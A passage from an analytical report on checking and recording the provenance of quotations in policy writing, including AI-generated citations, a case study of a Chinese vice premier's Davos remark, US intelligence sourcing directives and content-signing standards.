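The checker may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the report. Li and colleagues warn that a model may repeat the wording of the claim instead of testing it against the source. Two models trained on the same web pages may both mark Albright's supposed remark about Siberia as genuine. Naser found that 95.6% of references produced by at least three models were real, so agreement is useful evidence that a scholarly work exists. It is much weaker evidence that someone said a famous sentence, and requiring it would rule out many obscure but real sources that only one model produced.

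Human readers can share the author's errors too. A colleague who also believes that Norvia is hostile may not question Dreve's sentence, and one who doesn't read Norvian has to trust the same translation. An outside reader who knows the language is less likely to repeat the author's mistakes than a second AI model or a close colleague.

He and colleagues recommend screening with their tool and having experts follow up the serious flags, giving priority to citations that support central conclusions. For a report on Norvia, it makes sense to run software on all 200 footnotes and have a person read the original passages behind the five most important quotations, whether or not the software flags them. At the medical rate of major errors, about 16 footnotes would be seriously wrong, and a tool that finds half of them, as Sarol and colleagues' did, would miss eight.

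## Recording where a statement came from

Checking a finished report is slow partly because authors often don't keep the evidence behind each quotation, so a reader or a program has to work backwards from the footnote. Provenance is the recorded path of a statement from its first appearance to the page that cites it. An author can write that path down quickly while the source is still open, but a checker a year later may need hours to reconstruct it and sometimes can't.

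A record lets somebody else check a quotation, though it doesn't make the quotation true. It also helps with two problems that most checking tools ignore. If the records for three reports about Norvia all lead to one newspaper story, the analyst knows to count the story once. If the newspaper later withdraws the story, each author can find every passage that relied on it.

### What a record of an official's statement holds

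Suppose Dreve made his remark about AGI in a public speech. An author who quotes it should keep:

- the Norvian words, with the sentences before and after them, so that another translator can try them and a reader can see whether Dreve was describing a view he rejects
- his name and the office he held that day
- the date, place and occasion, including whether he was reading a prepared text or answering a question
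- the type of text, such as a recording, a full transcript, an official summary or a press report
- the translator's name, or the name and version of the AI model that translated the words
- a saved copy of the page or recording, with the date of saving and the page number or minute
- every intermediary between Dreve and the author, such as an interpreter, a news agency or a blogger

The type of text determines whether quotation marks are justified, since the wording of an official summary belongs to whoever wrote it.

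The list of intermediaries is especially useful if one of them was a chatbot. An author who later found the sentence in the transcript can cite the transcript. If the author never found the transcript, the record will have an obvious gap that an editor can ask about before publication.

### The "gray rhino" at Davos

In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice premier, spoke at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as evidence that China wants to cooperate on AI. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI.

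In MIRI's version, Ding warns that if "this reckless competition among countries" continues, "we will see a 'gray rhino'", which MIRI explains in brackets as a blatant, severe and ignored threat. After a cut, the quotation resumes with "We stand ready", and Ding offers to help write rules under the United Nations so that AI becomes "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not "Pandora's Box".

MIRI's footnote gives the event, the date and a video from C-SPAN, an American public-affairs broadcaster, starting at 38:05. A recording is the best possible source. But the footnote calls the occasion a speech, and the remark is not in the published speech. The forum's transcript, Ding (2025), in *Davos 2025*, doesn't mention a rhino or Pandora's box, and it mentions AI mainly as an opportunity that poorer countries should share. The Chinese foreign ministry's English text, Ding (2025), in *Special Address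 by H.E. Ding Xuexiang*, covers the same prepared address.

Ding made the remark afterwards, in reply to Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder, as the state newspaper China Daily reported. A checker who had only the official speech could therefore have flagged a real quotation as invented.

The answer has several other English versions. *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025) is an official summary in reported speech. The website Geopolitechs published what it called a transcript, although parts of it are also in reported speech. China Daily (2025) published another report on its Hong Kong site two days after the event.

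| Version | What Ding warned against | What he said about the UN |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | "reckless competition among countries" | "We stand ready" to take part in discussing rules |
| Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai | "a disorderly competition" | It is important to support the UN's central role |
| Geopolitechs | "uncontrolled competition among nations" | He called for supporting the UN's central role |
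| China Daily | "disorderly competition among nations" | He called on countries to support the UN |

MIRI's wording probably came from a live interpreter, because the phrase "under the framework of the United Nations and its core" makes little sense and looks like a slip for a framework with the UN at its core. If so, the interpreter chose "reckless". "Disorderly competition" is the usual English for *wuxu jingzheng* (无序竞争), a stock phrase in Chinese economic policy. If Ding used that phrase, he was complaining about a lack of rules, and "reckless" makes him sound more alarmed than he was. MIRI, the consulate and Geopolitechs give only English, so comparing them can't establish what he said. Someone who knows Chinese could check the recording, if Ding's own voice is audible.

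For an analyst of intentions, "We stand ready" matters more. It commits China to taking part, whereas the other versions contain only a general call to support the UN. Those three versions shouldn't be counted as independent sources against MIRI's, because they may all derive from one official account, and a summary could easily have dropped the phrase. The case that China has offered to take part doesn't depend on the phrase, since MIRI also quotes a written foreign ministry initiative from 2023 that supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI.

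The cut in the middle of the quotation changes little. The sentence removed from the consulate's summary was about the UN's experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity, and would have helped MIRI's argument. Leaving out what Ding said just before the quotation is more serious, because an analyst asking whether China is racing would want to know it. According to the consulate, he said that China was developing AI mainly for its economy and its people's living standards, would not engage in "excessive international competition", and was confident that it could manage the technology.

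None of the four versions specifies what disaster the rhino stands for. Ding may have meant loss of control, but the quotation doesn't establish that. Readers may assume he did because MIRI lists his remark directly after Xi's 2026 warning about loss of control.

The press reports also show how a paraphrase can end up in quotation marks. The consulate's summary has a 30-word sentence of reported speech about balancing development and security, and the Hong Kong report prints the same 30 words as a direct quotation from Ding. Two outlets also quote his comparison of AI to a car in different words. China Daily has "we can't confidently press the accelerator", and Geopolitechs has "we cannot confidently step on the accelerator". Both are fair translations, but an analyst shouldn't base an argument on the verb in either.

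On this evidence, MIRI's quotation is genuine and its cuts don't reverse the meaning. A better footnote would say that Ding was answering a question, give his Chinese words and note that the English is an interpreter's.

### Sourcing rules in US intelligence

American intelligence agencies have formal rules for recording where a statement came from. A report by Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) traces these rules to the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which it says incorporated findings from the 9/11 and WMD commissions. The claim about the WMD Commission is doubtful, because that commission didn't report until March 2005, after the act had become law.

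ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, tells analysts to describe how credible their sources are and to consider possible deception. They must keep information separate from their own assumptions and explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. Agencies have to review their reports against these standards and give ODNI an annual status report.

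ICD 203 also defines words for probability, with "unlikely" meaning 20–45% and "very likely" meaning 80–95%. In the earlier example, two extra copies of Dreve's sentence raised the analyst's estimate from 43% to 87%. Under the directive, she would first have called it "unlikely" that Norvia seeks superiority, and then "very likely".

ODNI's companion directive on sourcing, ICD 206, requires a numbered endnote whenever a specific judgment depends on a source. The note must identify the originator, title and date, and either the note or the main text must describe the source's quality. The directive strongly encourages a summary of which sources matter most and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict one another. If a source could change or disappear, as a web page can, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. But ICD 206 does not require the original-language words or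 the translator's name, so an analyst could comply fully and still record only an English version of Dreve's sentence.

Neither directive mentions AI, but ICS 206-01, a newer standard on citing open sources, does. ODNI issued it on 2 December 2024 to replace a 2017 version that, according to Federal News Network, was not public. Earlier that year the agencies' open-source strategy had warned of generative AI's "inaccuracies and hallucinations", as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

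According to Pangea Research, which publishes guides to open-source work, ICS 206-01 treats an AI tool as a source whose reliability the reader must be able to judge. In *ICS 206–01*, Zubic lists the details an analyst should record, including the tool's name and version, the origin of its training data and its measured performance. If a data company supplied information it had collected from others, the citation should also name the original creator and describe any changes.

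Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's example description of a generative AI source. The description names the platform and gives the prompt, which asks for a report on Beijing and ends, "Include citations from National Geographic," the kind of request that leads models to invent references. A reader learns how the analyst obtained the text, but not whether the *National Geographic* articles exist. ICD 206's preference for the most original source partly solves this problem. An analyst who follows both rules would cite the AI tool for its summary of Dreve's speech and the transcript for anything Dreve said.

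ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* followed in January 2025. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that sourcing standards should cover the data given to a model, the prompts and the reasons for choosing that model. It says the new directive includes provisions meant to help, but the agencies have more to do.

Records of sources could also help agencies withdraw bad information. An ODNI technical specification defines a citation format that lets collectors see how often others use their reports. The same data could show an agency which assessments relied on a discredited report, such as the fabricator's report that stayed in use before the Iraq war.

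### Journals, think tanks and governments

Most rules outside intelligence work cover whether an author used AI, which reveals little about where a particular statement came from. *Nature* requires authors to disclose certain uses, as George notes. Since 2023 arXiv has told authors to report significant use of text-generating AI and has held them responsible for everything in the paper, including errors the AI introduced. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, comes closer to a sourcing rule by telling authors not to cite AI-generated material as a primary source.

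Think tanks have no common standard, and each publisher sets its own rules. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, rejects submissions to its Cogs of War section if it suspects a machine wrote them. That rule may improve the prose, but it doesn't require anyone to check the footnotes.

For US civilian agencies, George points to a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, that prioritizes faster AI adoption while keeping minimum safeguards for high-impact systems. She proposes that governments also require a reference audit before publishing research they commissioned, much as they require financial audits. Academic publishers already share screening systems such as the STM Integrity Hub.

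An audit has a clear advantage over disclosure because it tests the sources whether or not the author admits to using AI. It could be organised like a financial audit, in which the auditor is independent of the people who keep the books and works from their receipts. A reference auditor would likewise need the author's source records, or would have to reconstruct them and bill the government for the time.

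Penalties have mostly come case by case, such as Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government or a journal's retraction of a paper. Neither penalty requires an author to show, before publication, where a quotation came from. The US intelligence rules require much more, but the public never sees the sourcing.

### What a signed file can prove

Cryptographic signatures can reveal changes to the saved copy in a source record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, publishes a standard for signing images, video, audio and some documents. The publisher's software calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the file's contents, and stores it with details such as the date and any edits. It then signs this information with a secret key. A reader's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching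 public key. If anyone has altered the file since the publisher signed it, the check fails.

Suppose Norvia's technology ministry signed the transcript of Dreve's speech. Readers could confirm that the file came from someone with the ministry's key and that nobody had changed it since. If the ministry later softened his sentence about AGI, the older signed copy would be strong evidence that the ministry had published the harsher version.

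The signature wouldn't show that the transcript was accurate, because the ministry could have edited it before signing. A think tank could also sign a report full of invented footnotes, and ENISA could have validly signed its 2025 survey with the dead links in place. Proof of the publisher's identity is only as reliable as the organisation that vouched for the key, and anyone who stole the key could sign forgeries.

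A signature on a file doesn't carry over to words that somebody copies from it. Once a blogger translates Dreve's sentence, nothing connects the English to the signed transcript, so the signature can't show whether a translation or paraphrase is fair. A signed copy of the C-SPAN video would prove that C-SPAN had issued it, but not that "reckless" was the right word. A missing signature is poor evidence of forgery, because many websites remove the signed information from uploaded files and most genuine files never had any.

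### Costs and objections

A full record can endanger people. If the guest who reported Dreve's private remark works for the Norvian government, a note naming the guest could get them fired or imprisoned. Intelligence agencies deal with this by describing a source's access and reliability without naming the person. A think tank could do the same and show the name only to an editor. Readers would then have to trust the editor, because they couldn't verify the quotation themselves.

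Records also take time. If each one took 15 minutes, a report with 200 footnotes would need 50 extra hours, but the five quotations that support its main judgment would need only an hour and a quarter. It makes sense to keep full records for those five and ordinary footnotes for background facts. According to Pangea Research, ICS 206-01 similarly allows less detail in a daily media summary than in a finished assessment.

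In an emergency, there may not be time to make even five records. ICD 206 lets agencies issue an urgent report without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. That is sensible for a warning of an attack, but a government could act on a false quotation within hours. A short note that nobody has yet checked the quotation against a transcript would take seconds to add and would reach the reader in time.

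A record that looks complete can create false confidence. A language model can invent a Norvian sentence, a translator and a timestamp as easily as a footnote, and a busy author might ask one to fill in the form. The Cipher Brief warns that analytic methods can become a "performative" exercise, and the same can happen with these records. The best protection is to have a second person open the saved copy and find the words. Even an honest and detailed record can mislead, as MIRI's did by describing Ding's answer as part of a speech.

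Disclosure rules have a different weakness in that authors can ignore them, as some probably did at the four supercomputing conferences. Authors have little reason to disclose AI use if admitting it invites suspicion and staying silent rarely has consequences. Some may not know that a co-author used a chatbot, just as the West Midlands chief constable didn't at first know about Copilot. An editor can ask for the transcript of Dreve's speech without knowing how the author found the quotation.
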